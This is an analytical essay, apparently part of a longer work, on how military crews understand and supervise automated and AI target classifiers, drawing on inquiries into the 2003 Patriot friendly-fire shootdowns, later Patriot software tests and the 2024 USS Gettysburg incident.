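People who have neither a system's rules nor long experience with it tend to guess what it can do from their own abilities. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) cites earlier evidence that people use their own eyesight to guess what an AI system can detect. This often lets them predict its mistakes, but some still surprise them. In Müller's own experiments, participants rated a simulated system that highlighted people near railway tracks. She told them that its only task was to detect people and that it could not judge danger. Their ratings still depended more on how close the people stood to the tracks than on any other factor she varied, as if they were judging a train driver.

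Learned systems can match people's accuracy while failing on different cases. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared people with a video model on 1,200 short clips, asking whether two objects would touch. The model was right 73.2 per cent of the time and people 74.2 per cent. The model's majority answer over eight training runs differed from the human majority on 26.4 per cent of clips, whereas two halves of the human group differed from each other on only 4.8 per cent. Two individuals would disagree more often than that, because large groups average out individual mistakes. The differences between the model and people also followed a pattern, with the model doing better on clips of linked objects and about ten percentage points worse on clips of falling dominoes.

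Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, found something similar with photographs. Models usually beat people on clear images, but people's errors overlapped more with one another's than with any model's. Machines can still see well despite this difference. In the tests reported in *LAION-C* (2025), the best vision models matched or beat people even on strangely distorted images that the models had probably never seen in training.

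A crew with time to check only one label in ten will probably choose the blurred or ambiguous cases, where its own judgment is also poor, and let the clear ones through. But the classifier's oddest mistakes may be among the clear ones. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) notes that image changes too small for a person to see can make a classifier's accuracy collapse.

The same difference can help a crew that has its own view of the target, because a human check is more useful when the human and the machine make different mistakes. An air defence crew that has only a track cannot tell that the case would have looked easy to someone who could see the target.

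An absurd mistake can also lead a crew to distrust a system on tasks it does well. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which people rated a system as less accurate after it failed on tasks they considered easy than after it failed on hard ones. A crew that sees its system miss a man under a cardboard box may stop believing it about aircraft, even if its record there is better than the crew's own.

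### Displayed reasons

Some systems display a confidence score or highlight the part of an image that supposedly led to the label. If such an explanation is faithful, meaning it shows what actually produced the output, it can replace some of the missing rules. An operator who learns that a classifier responded to the forest track beside a lorry, rather than the lorry itself, can dismiss the label at once.

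An unfaithful explanation could do more harm than none. Suppose the classifier responded to the forest track, but the display highlights a long pipe on the lorry's roof. The operator checks the picture, sees something that might be a launch tube, and accepts the label. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled operators in much the same way. Researchers have to test whether an explanation tool is faithful, because a crew cannot tell from the display.

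Asking a system to rate a case's difficulty may not help much either. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested language models on a graduate economics exam, with an irrelevant detail added to some of the problems. The detail hurt performance most on problems the models had rated as easy. The models could identify the very hardest problems, but otherwise their ratings barely tracked how often they succeeded. Exam questions are very different from radar tracks, and a classifier's confidence score works differently from a written rating. Still, a crew would need evidence from its own system before treating high confidence as a reason to skip a check.

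### Working with an opaque partner

Some philosophers think operators need a different kind of understanding. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) compares them with the handlers of military dogs. A handler cannot inspect a dog's mind but does not need to, because long experience with the dog gives the handler a sense of when it is likely to misbehave. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals act as they do. Similarly, a tank commander may sense that something is wrong with a vehicle before being able to say what.

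Wood therefore wants handlers to start working with an AI system while developers are still training it. They would learn what data it uses, watch the mistakes it makes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would use their gut feelings as a quick check when there is no time to examine data or explanations, and they would have a duty to halt a strike that seemed too dangerous. They would also help investigate failures and have a say in retraining.

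Wood and Rebera argue that, by default, commanders should not deploy an opaque system. They treat judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. They would allow deployment only when a commander otherwise expects to run out of judgment and has no better alternative, such as a more predictable system or a capable subordinate. The commander can then limit where and for how long the system operates, and superiors can withhold it from people who lack the judgment to use it.

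The proposal to break the system during training is the best answer to rare failures. Handlers can create fog or jamming in a test instead of waiting for it to occur, so they can collect failures far faster than the 3/n formula would suggest for ordinary service. The Marines learned more about DARPA's camera in a day than they would have from months of watching people walk past it.

A crew may know some of a system's weaknesses and still be unable to sense a failure as it happens. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long held opposing views of intuition, but in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) they agreed that its quality depends on how predictable the environment is and how much chance a person has had to learn its regularities. Confidence is not a reliable sign that an intuition is right. A dog may hesitate or strain at the lead before it misbehaves, and its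 handler can learn these signs by seeing them many times. If a classifier's wrong labels look no different from its right ones, its operator has no such sign to learn, even after years of practice.

Familiarity can also hide what a partner is responding to. Clever Hans, a horse famous in the early 1900s for apparently doing arithmetic, was responding to cues that his owner, who knew him well, did not realise he was giving. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* recounts the case as a warning to researchers, but it applies to handlers too. Wood partly concedes the point in a footnote, acknowledging that owners are not always better at predicting their animals' behaviour and that prediction takes some technical knowledge as well as familiarity.

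Wood accepts other limits to the comparison. Novel environments will always be difficult for AI systems, and explanations may give handlers a false sense of security. A dog also makes its mistakes alone, whereas networked systems can spread a failure across many weapons. A crew that asks a neighbouring battery for a second opinion may then get the same error, and would lack the independent evidence that let NORAD staff recognise a false alarm.

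Short decision times favour Wood and Rebera in one respect, because a commander can decide on deployment and limits hours before an attack. But under their test for deployment, anyone who has delegated tasks properly should end the mission with almost no capacity for judgment left, since otherwise the delegation was unnecessary. One of their examples is a system that launches interceptors by itself when preset conditions are met. A commander who followed their advice would be supervising that system during the attack when least able to notice that it had gone wrong.

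Frequent updates are the biggest problem for the comparison with animals, because retraining might change a system's behaviour every few weeks, while a dog's temperament does not change that often. Handlers could keep a list of every trick that has fooled the system and retest them all after each update, which would quickly show whether the old weaknesses remained. Finding new weaknesses would take longer, and until then handlers' gut feelings would be about a version no longer in service. An armed force that wants handlers to know their systems as well as they know their dogs may have to keep each version in use for longer than the Pentagon's strategy favours.

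## The inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq supervised a system that engineers had programmed with explicit rules. They still shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American fighter fired on a Patriot radar.

The Royal Air Force (RAF) and the US Army held boards of inquiry. US Central Command, which ran the war, published short findings, and the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's overall performance in the war. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, also asked Hawley's laboratory to explain why crews had made such mistakes. The Army boards' reports and the full Defense Science Board report remain secret. The public record consists of official summaries, quotations and journalism, and parts of it conflict.

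### Patriot's two modes

Two soldiers run a Patriot battery's engagements from a compartment on the back of a truck. During a battle, both see the same digital map, on which icons mark each track as friend, foe or unknown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

In semi-automatic mode, operators get somewhat more help from the computer than they did with Hawk, Patriot's predecessor, but they still decide whether to fire. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace shared with friendly aircraft, so the risk of misidentification is far greater.

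When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for operators to handle each step of an engagement themselves. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but Patriot shot none down, and the Army came to trust the automatic mode. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

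Hawley's main complaint about the design is that once automatic mode is on, operators have few chances to influence how the system conducts an engagement.

According to the Defense Science Board (2005), Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and it had no role against enemy aircraft. Crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. In both shootdowns the screen showed a missile, so neither crew chose to attack an aircraft.

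### The British Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two RAF Tornado bombers were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. British records give the date as 22 March, because it was not yet midnight in London. The second Tornado had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and the navigator. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF board's findings.

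The battery's crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a track with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared, heading straight for the battery. The crew queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, and got no reply. The crew then fired in self-defence, which the rules of engagement allowed against anti-radiation missiles.

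The system had applied its criteria correctly. Patriot identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria had to cover the many types of anti-radiation missile on sale or in service around the world, so they were very broad, and a descending Tornado whose transponder did not reply met them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was likely to fire.

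The transponder was silent because of a fault, most likely a loss of power. Some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning, and the Tornado's crew had checked that the switches were in the right position. Ground staff had tested the transponder before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission.

The battery's equipment for Mode 4, an encrypted IFF mode, was working. The battery could not use Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, because nobody had loaded the codes. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. How much they mattered depends on what was wrong with the aircraft's transponder, since one with no power would have been silent in Mode 1 too.

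The battery also had little contact with other units because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and received no data on the wider airspace. The board thought that with this data the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT master's thesis, argues that the radio relay was too slow to help once the symbol had appeared. But headquarters could have used it beforehand to send the crew IFF codes and narrower missile criteria, both of which the crew could type in by hand.

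McCarthy also reconstructs what each group believed. The crew thought it was under attack and that Mode 4 was enough to identify friendly aircraft. Headquarters may also have thought Mode 4 was enough, which would explain why it let the battery operate alone. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 performed very poorly in the war and had done so in many earlier training exercises, so other people had reason to know it was unreliable. The more often friendly transponders fail to answer, the weaker a missing reply is as evidence that an aircraft is hostile, but this crew had no reason to discount a missing reply.

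The RAF board concluded that if the crew had held its fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew did not need to understand why the label was wrong for this to work, but it could not tell that waiting was safe. If the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, it might have destroyed the radar while the crew waited. The Army had also trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and paid little attention to recognising false alarms.

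The sources disagree about how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. A press report in the AI Incident Database, an archive of accidents involving automated systems, places the Tornado about 16 miles from the battery, or one minute's flying time. The minute may therefore be the time until the supposed missile would have arrived, and the ten seconds may be how much of that time the crew had left to decide.

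The difference affects what anyone could have expected of the crew. A practised operator with a minute could check the track's speed and watch for a change of course, but one with ten seconds can do little more than accept or reject the label. Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

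### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any battery fired. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone returned its launcher to ready. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, however, a routine order to ready the launchers was now in effect an order to fire.

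On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq, where the Army expected missile attacks with chemical warheads. The most detailed account of what the soldiers on the ground saw is in *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004). Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had lived with the Patriot battalion involved but left before the shootdown, and he relied on unnamed sources for this part. They told him that the screen in Echo Battery showed a ballistic missile launched from inside Iraq and heading for the battery's own position. Several batteries appeared to be tracking it. The crew had seen many false tracks in previous weeks, and this one did not look like any of them.

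The tactical director at battalion headquarters then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the director only meant the batteries to prepare. He either did not know that they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles or had forgotten under pressure. The first available launcher fired, and the missile killed White.

Central Command found instead that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Both versions could describe the same order, since it had the same effect either way. But in Hawley's version the tactical director misunderstood the state of his own system, while in Central Command's he may have understood the system and been wrong only about the target.

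Central Command and Hawley also disagree about what the track on the screen represented. Central Command found that two batteries and the command centre had all mistaken White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley writes that the track corresponded to no object and that electromagnetic interference between radars had produced it. Patriot's newer interceptor, the PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. In his account, the seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found White's F/A-18 instead.

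*Machine Failing*, Ding's study of military software, describes a mechanism that could partly reconcile these accounts. When nearby Patriot radars followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false missile track. White's aircraft might then have caused the track without being where the track placed it. The explanation draws on work by Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, who called it an informed guess. Recordings might have settled the question, but Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

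Central Command found that matching reports from different batteries left operators "increasingly confident" in the mistaken belief that they were all seeing the same hostile missile. The batteries all used the same kind of radar, so they had no independent check like the one that exposed NORAD's false alarm. If the radars were interfering with one another, a second battery's report added no evidence and may have been part of the fault. Echo Battery received wrong information from other units, while the crew that shot down the Tornado had received too little.

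Echo's operators could have opened a display showing the track's speed, which should distinguish an aircraft from a missile. Riggs's sources said the interceptors were on their way before anyone could look. Even if they had looked, the check might have failed, because interference that creates a false track may also give it a false speed.

About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery had more time. The other F/A-18 in White's flight had suddenly changed on Alpha's screen from an unknown aircraft to a second ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but its officers waited, examined the flight data and held their fire. If Riggs's sources are right, this is the clearest case from the war of a Patriot crew diagnosing a wrong label during an engagement, and the crew did it with the displays it already had.

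The next day, Echo's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles. The battery had lost contact with headquarters and had the authority to fire on its own, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft, in which case the officers were right not to fire. But they had not worked out that the labels were wrong, and they would have let a real missile through for the same reason.

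There had been warnings before the invasion. Riggs was in the battalion's operations centre in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A Patriot battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks. An internal Army report later found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait about these tracks, and that telling them could have reduced the problem.

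An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the interceptors in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight. The screen in Echo Battery showed that the target had been destroyed, and Hawley doubts that the crew knew it had fired at an aircraft. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

### The F-16 and the Patriot radar

The third incident happened on Monday 24 March, although Ding puts it two days after the Tornado shootdown, which would be 25 March. Central Command announced it that Tuesday, but its spokesman said it had happened on Monday, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. A US defence official also gave Monday in a news agency report, Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003).

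A Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. Like the Patriot crews, the pilot had received an accurate but incomplete warning and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Another pilot complained that Patriot radars regularly locked on to friendly aircraft and that pilots had no idea where the batteries were.

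It is less clear why the radar locked on. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. If so, nobody was at the console to notice a mistake, and the incident is evidence about unattended automation rather than about what crews understood. But the claim is weak evidence. The official quoted by Dawn gave a simpler explanation for the lack of casualties, which was that the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

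### How many missile labels were false

Hawley's 2007 report counts 11 Patriot engagements by US units in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent. Ding counts 12 engagements, including three friendly-fire incidents, or 25 per cent. The extra incident appears to be the one involving an F-16, in which the Patriot crew did not fire, so 11 is the better count of engagements in which Patriot crews fired.

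Neither percentage shows how often a missile label was wrong, because both leave out the false labels that nobody acted on, including the one Alpha Battery saw when it decided to hold fire. A crew looking at a missile symbol needs to know what share of such symbols are false, and that share depends heavily on how many friendly aircraft are in the sky.

The Defense Science Board supplies the figures for a rough calculation. In 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Suppose that the system labels every real missile correctly and wrongly labels a fraction e of friendly sorties as missiles. The expected number of false labels is 41,000 × e, and their share of all missile labels is:

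41,000e / (9 + 41,000e)

The true value of e is not public, so the error rates in this table are assumptions:

| Assumed error rate per friendly sortie | Expected false missile labels | Total missile labels | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 13.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 50 | 82% |

With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the system handles 99.99 per cent of friendly sorties correctly, but about 4 of its 13 missile labels are false. A crew told only the 99.99 per cent figure would reasonably think a missile label was almost certain to be right.

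The real share of missile labels that were false could have been much higher. One aircraft may pass several batteries on a single sortie, and each one could mislabel it. The Defense Science Board noted that with some 60 batteries in the region, the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. Some tracks also matched no object. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks, and just 200 of them would mean that about 96 per cent of missile labels were false. Counting only nine real missiles may overstate the share somewhat, because Iraq also fired several that Patriot did not engage, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*.

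Such a calculation is most useful before a battle. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* relates the same figures to the difficulty of picking out real targets among many possible false ones. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. A commander who had made the calculation could have kept batteries out of automatic mode or required a speed check before every launch.

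Knowing the rate of false labels would have helped the crews less during an engagement. If 31 per cent of missile labels are false, the label on the screen is still probably right, and a crew that dismissed it would let a real missile through about two times in three. This would have been dangerous in Iraq, where Patriot engaged nine missiles. None of them caused any damage or deaths, so the Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success.

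The odds of a correct label were very different for the Tornado, which the Patriot classified as an anti-radiation missile. These missiles usually come from aircraft, and the Los Angeles Times reported that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, so almost every such label was likely to be false. The crew could not have known this in the first days of the invasion, but the people who set the Patriot's missile criteria could at least have considered how likely an Iraqi air attack was.

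### Why the crews accepted the labels

The Army board blamed training. In passages that Hawley quotes from its secret report, the board criticised "rote drills" that left little room for judgment and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. Hawley agrees, but he traces the problem back much further than the crews. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct this, and crews did not learn about it from their training or written procedures. After 1991, users went on believing that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

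Drills made this worse by giving crews a false sense of competence. Crews who performed the routines well believed they were ready for combat, and evaluations that tested the same routines reinforced this belief. Hawley describes these crews as brittle in the same way as the software. General Vane asked him how anyone could be vigilant at the right moment in a job that consisted of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

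This explanation combines automation bias with a faulty mental model, and the two need different remedies. Telling crews to trust the system less would address the automation bias. By 3 April, Echo's officers had learned to trust it much less, but they still had no way to tell a real missile from a false one.

The Defense Science Board put more weight on equipment. It cited poor IFF and poor information sharing, and described a Patriot battery on the battlefield as potentially "very much alone". It was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed Mode 4 even though exercises had often shown its weakness. The equipment explanation fits the Tornado very well, since a working transponder would have prevented the label. It fits the F/A-18 less well. If the track matched no aircraft, no transponder could have answered, and Echo Battery was in contact with other units that repeated its mistake. Better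 links between batteries would have helped only if at least one battery had an independent source of information.

Hawley and Scharre also see the shootdowns as normal accidents in Perrow's sense. The F/A-18 shootdown is the better example. An ambiguous order, launchers on standby, a battery in automatic mode and interference between radars each did little harm alone, but together they killed a pilot within seconds. False tracks had been appearing for weeks by then, though, so the risk that a crew would fire at one was foreseeable, even if the exact combination may not have been.

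Ding argues that most of the flaws were known and that the Army and Raytheon had not fixed them. He accepts that the F/A-18 shootdown has features of a normal accident, but not that the Tornado shootdown does. He cites Scharre's finding that tests had shown the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that nobody had corrected the problem or told operators about it. He considers the underlying cause to be the waterfall method of buying software.

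Hawley's case has the best documentary support, because much of the evidence dates from before the war. In a 1992 paper, he had warned the Army about relying on automatic mode. A senior technical specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

Ding goes too far, however, when he argues that more experienced operators could probably not have reduced the risk by much, since they would still have had very little time and information. That may be true of the crew that fired on the Tornado, particularly if it had only ten seconds. But Alpha Battery avoided a third shootdown by using a little extra time and ordinary flight data. Ding also overlooks a simpler remedy than new software. Even if Raytheon could not change the missile criteria before the war, the Army could have told crews which aircraft were likely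 to meet them.

### Knowledge that existed and knowledge that did not

The crew that fired on the Tornado lacked knowledge that other people had. Engineers could read the criteria the Patriot system used to identify an anti-radiation missile, and testers had seen the system misclassify aircraft as missiles. An instructor could have told the crew that a descending aircraft with a broken transponder might appear on their display with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile. After the shootdown, the RAF board could state which features of the flight had met the criteria and recommend narrower ones.

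Perhaps no one knows what criteria a learned system uses to classify a target. If a classifier trained on radar data had mislabelled the Tornado, investigators could replay the track and vary its speed and angle of descent until the label changed. They would learn something about which speeds and angles cause the error, but they would have no list of criteria to check their findings against, and other combinations of inputs might produce the same mistake.

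The F/A-18 shootdown shows that written rules do not guarantee this knowledge either. Soldiers in the battalion struggled to work out how to tell a false missile track from a real one, and their commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative. The company's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise on them. Engineers had written rules for each radar, but the rules did not describe how several radars would affect one another's signals. A learned classifier using data from such radars could mislabel a real aircraft as a missile or correctly classify a track that should not exist, and its crew would see the same missile symbol in both cases.

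## Tests, later shootdowns and AI targeting since 2003

By the end of 2004, the US Army knew a good deal about why its Patriot crews had shot down friendly aircraft. Hawley's team had told General Vane that soldiers, not the automated system, should make the final decision to fire, and that the job needed more expert crews. The Defense Science Board agreed, and wanted operators to control more of each engagement and to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Over the next two years the Army tested new Patriot software together with a new way of organising the people who used it. That test and several later ones give some evidence of whether crews understood the system better once its problems were known.

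### The PDB-6 test

Post-Deployment Build 6, or PDB-6, was software meant to correct many of the faults that the Iraq war exposed. The Army also used the PDB-6 test to try out a fire coordination centre, a team in the battalion's command post that could take over the decision to fire from the two soldiers in a battery's van. The idea was similar to the combat information centre on a Navy Aegis cruiser. To succeed, the centre had to improve the crew's picture of the airspace and still decide within seconds.

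The test unit trained from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. Hawley's team was alarmed because the soldiers were completing their scheduled training events without reaching the performance objectives. The courses put too little emphasis on air battles, which were the core of the test, and soldiers got poor feedback. In the test itself, crews engaged friendly aircraft, much as they had in 2003. Hawley also called the conditions that lead to such mistakes "all-too-frequent". The system dropped tracks or matched them wrongly, and units lost their network connections.

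Poorly trained soldiers might have failed under any arrangement, so these results do not show that the fire coordination centre was a bad idea. Hawley had warned before the test that weak training would undermine it for this reason. He does not report how many mistaken engagements there were, so his account cannot show whether crews did better or worse than in Iraq. The test does show that new software and a larger team were not enough to solve the problem.

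The Army's evaluators concluded that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, agreed and added that the new software had increased some operators' workload. According to Hawley, this meant Patriot would be too complex for its operators to use effectively unless training changed. Yet the request to release the software to units barely addressed the problem.

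When Hawley's team reviewed two decades of Patriot test reports, they found that many of the same human errors had appeared before the war. Evaluators had usually dismissed them as isolated training problems that could be fixed later, but most never were. Developers had assumed that operators would make up for the system's known errors in classifying tracks, but nobody had tested whether they could. Testers relied heavily on questionnaires to assess how soldiers affected the system's performance, but questionnaires are a poor way to find gaps in an operator's mental model, because operators new to a system often "don't know what they don't know".

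Developers kept looking for technical fixes for the misclassified tracks, including more artificial intelligence. More AI might produce fewer wrong labels, but it would not help crews recognise the ones that remained.

### Later Patriot tests

In a test in about 2008, Patriot detected and tracked a realistic anti-radiation missile, the type of target it had mistaken the Tornado for. The operator classified the missile correctly by hand, but DOT&E noted procedural errors by the operators. A harder test of understanding would have been to show the crew an aircraft with a missile's symbol and see whether anyone objected.

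The next major build, PDB-7, was tested between May 2012 and January 2013. It performed better than its predecessor against some threats and worse against others. DOT&E found that training still did not adequately prepare operators for complex engagements. Many of the test unit's experienced operators had moved to units about to deploy, so crews in the field may have been better than those in the test. But the transfers can't explain the whole result, because DOT&E had found the same weakness in the tests of PDB-6 and PDB-6.5.

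Several of DOT&E's earlier recommendations were also still open in 2013. DOT&E wanted the Army to test Patriot in exercises with allies and large numbers of different aircraft, and to launch targets without warning within a long window. Crews in Iraq had faced both conditions. If a crew knows a target missile is about to launch, it has little reason to wonder whether the missile symbol on its screen represents a real missile. The General Accounting Office had made a similar complaint about Aegis tests in 1988.

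Testing of PDB-8 ended in November 2017. Patriot successfully engaged all five targets, and DOT&E again judged the training inadequate for complex engagements. The findings are compatible because successfully engaging five real targets does not show whether a crew would hold fire on a friendly aircraft.

The test office therefore found the same shortcoming in four successive builds over about 11 years. "Complex engagements" is a broad term, and a crew could struggle with one because of slow teamwork or too many targets rather than a poor mental model. But these published assessments contain no sign that crews had become better at recognising a false label. A lack of money and time may be part of the reason. Hawley quotes a 2006 briefing in which the Army's test command saw no indication that units could spare the time, resources or people to train adequately on the Army's new digital command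 systems.

### The USS Gettysburg

The combat information centre that the Army took as its model has also had failures. The Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in the early hours of 22 December 2024.

The Gettysburg was helping protect the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from the Houthis, an Iran-backed group in Yemen that had been attacking ships with missiles and drones. Its crew mistook two fighters returning to the carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both. The two aviators in the first jet ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the ship also targeted a third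 fighter but did not fire.

The Navy released a redacted version of its investigation in December 2025. The official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the mistake to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier's group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning sailors speaking up when a superior seems to be wrong. The summary does not mention faulty equipment, although the investigation found a lot of it.

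The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently for some time, as had Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities. Link 16 was down for about three hours on the evening before the shootdown. A radar aircraft overhead had a faulty radar, and the Gettysburg had reduced its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed. Navy officials told TWZ that the IFF problem also affected other types of ship, and that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) says that no mechanical failures contributed, but it also lists the IFF and radar malfunctions. The statement can be true only if "mechanical" excludes electronics and software.

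The crew also had little practice with the ships and aircraft around it. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. The cruiser took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, and members of the watch did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. One official in the group told investigators that they never got the chance to find out that something did not work and try something else.

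The displays seem to have been less at fault. According to Seck, the two fighters appeared as "unknown", which fairly described what the ship's sensors could establish. The crew understood the label but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Houthi missiles and drones had been arriving that night, and observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The investigation also cites an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new shift had just taken over the combat information centre and did not know about the IFF fault.

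Knowing that one fact could easily have reversed the crew's conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that a ship meets 1,000 friendly aircraft and 100 missiles. No missile answers an IFF query. Working IFF gets a reply from 99 per cent of friendly aircraft, but faulty IFF gets one from only half.

| State of the IFF | Friendly aircraft that give no reply | Missiles that give no reply | Share of silent objects that are missiles |
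|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| Faulty | 500 | 100 | 17% |

A crew that believes its IFF is working will reasonably treat a silent object as a probable missile, but a crew that knows its IFF is faulty should treat it as a probable friend and look for other evidence. The crew that fired on the Tornado also inferred a missile from silence, but it could not have known about a fault in the aircraft. The Gettysburg's fault was on board, and several of the ship's sailors knew that the IFF often failed, but nobody properly informed the people deciding whether to fire.

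Investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). This fits the pattern of automation bias only partly, because the screen showed "unknown" and recommended nothing. The crew wrongly assumed that its equipment would have identified any friendly aircraft. Telling the crew to be more sceptical of the screen would not have helped much without also telling them which equipment had failed.

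### Whether anyone diagnosed the error in time

The Gettysburg's captain fired the second missile about a minute after the first. The investigation found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. It called his decision to fire neither reasonable nor prudent, because the available information, taken as a whole, pointed to friendly aircraft.

People outside the cruiser noticed the mistake first. Seck reports that a military lawyer on the carrier group's staff saw that an object previously identified as a missile now had the blue symbol of a friendly track. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Even so, the group's battle watch captain, who had the authority to halt an engagement, gave no such order for almost five minutes. At Three Mile Island, too, the person who made the correct diagnosis had not been acting on the wrong one,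 but the operators there had hours to respond rather than the seconds the pilots had.

Accounts of the second missile differ. Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* reports that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, which would mean somebody on board had realised the mistake. The aviators saw the missile's motor burn out and felt their aircraft shake as it went past. Both could be true if the ship's crew disarmed the missile late in its flight, but the aviators' account gives no reason to think the crew had recognised a mistake. The public accounts also don't explain why the ship never fired at the third jet.

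*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary published by Station HYPO before the findings came out, suggests a more troubling explanation for part of the crew's confusion. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, cites unnamed sources who told him that one operator had received a friendly IFF reply from the jet before the radar lost it. They said another had recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck in the computer. Eyer writes that the Navy had delivered the software with faults that delayed several kinds of identifying message, and had not told the crew.

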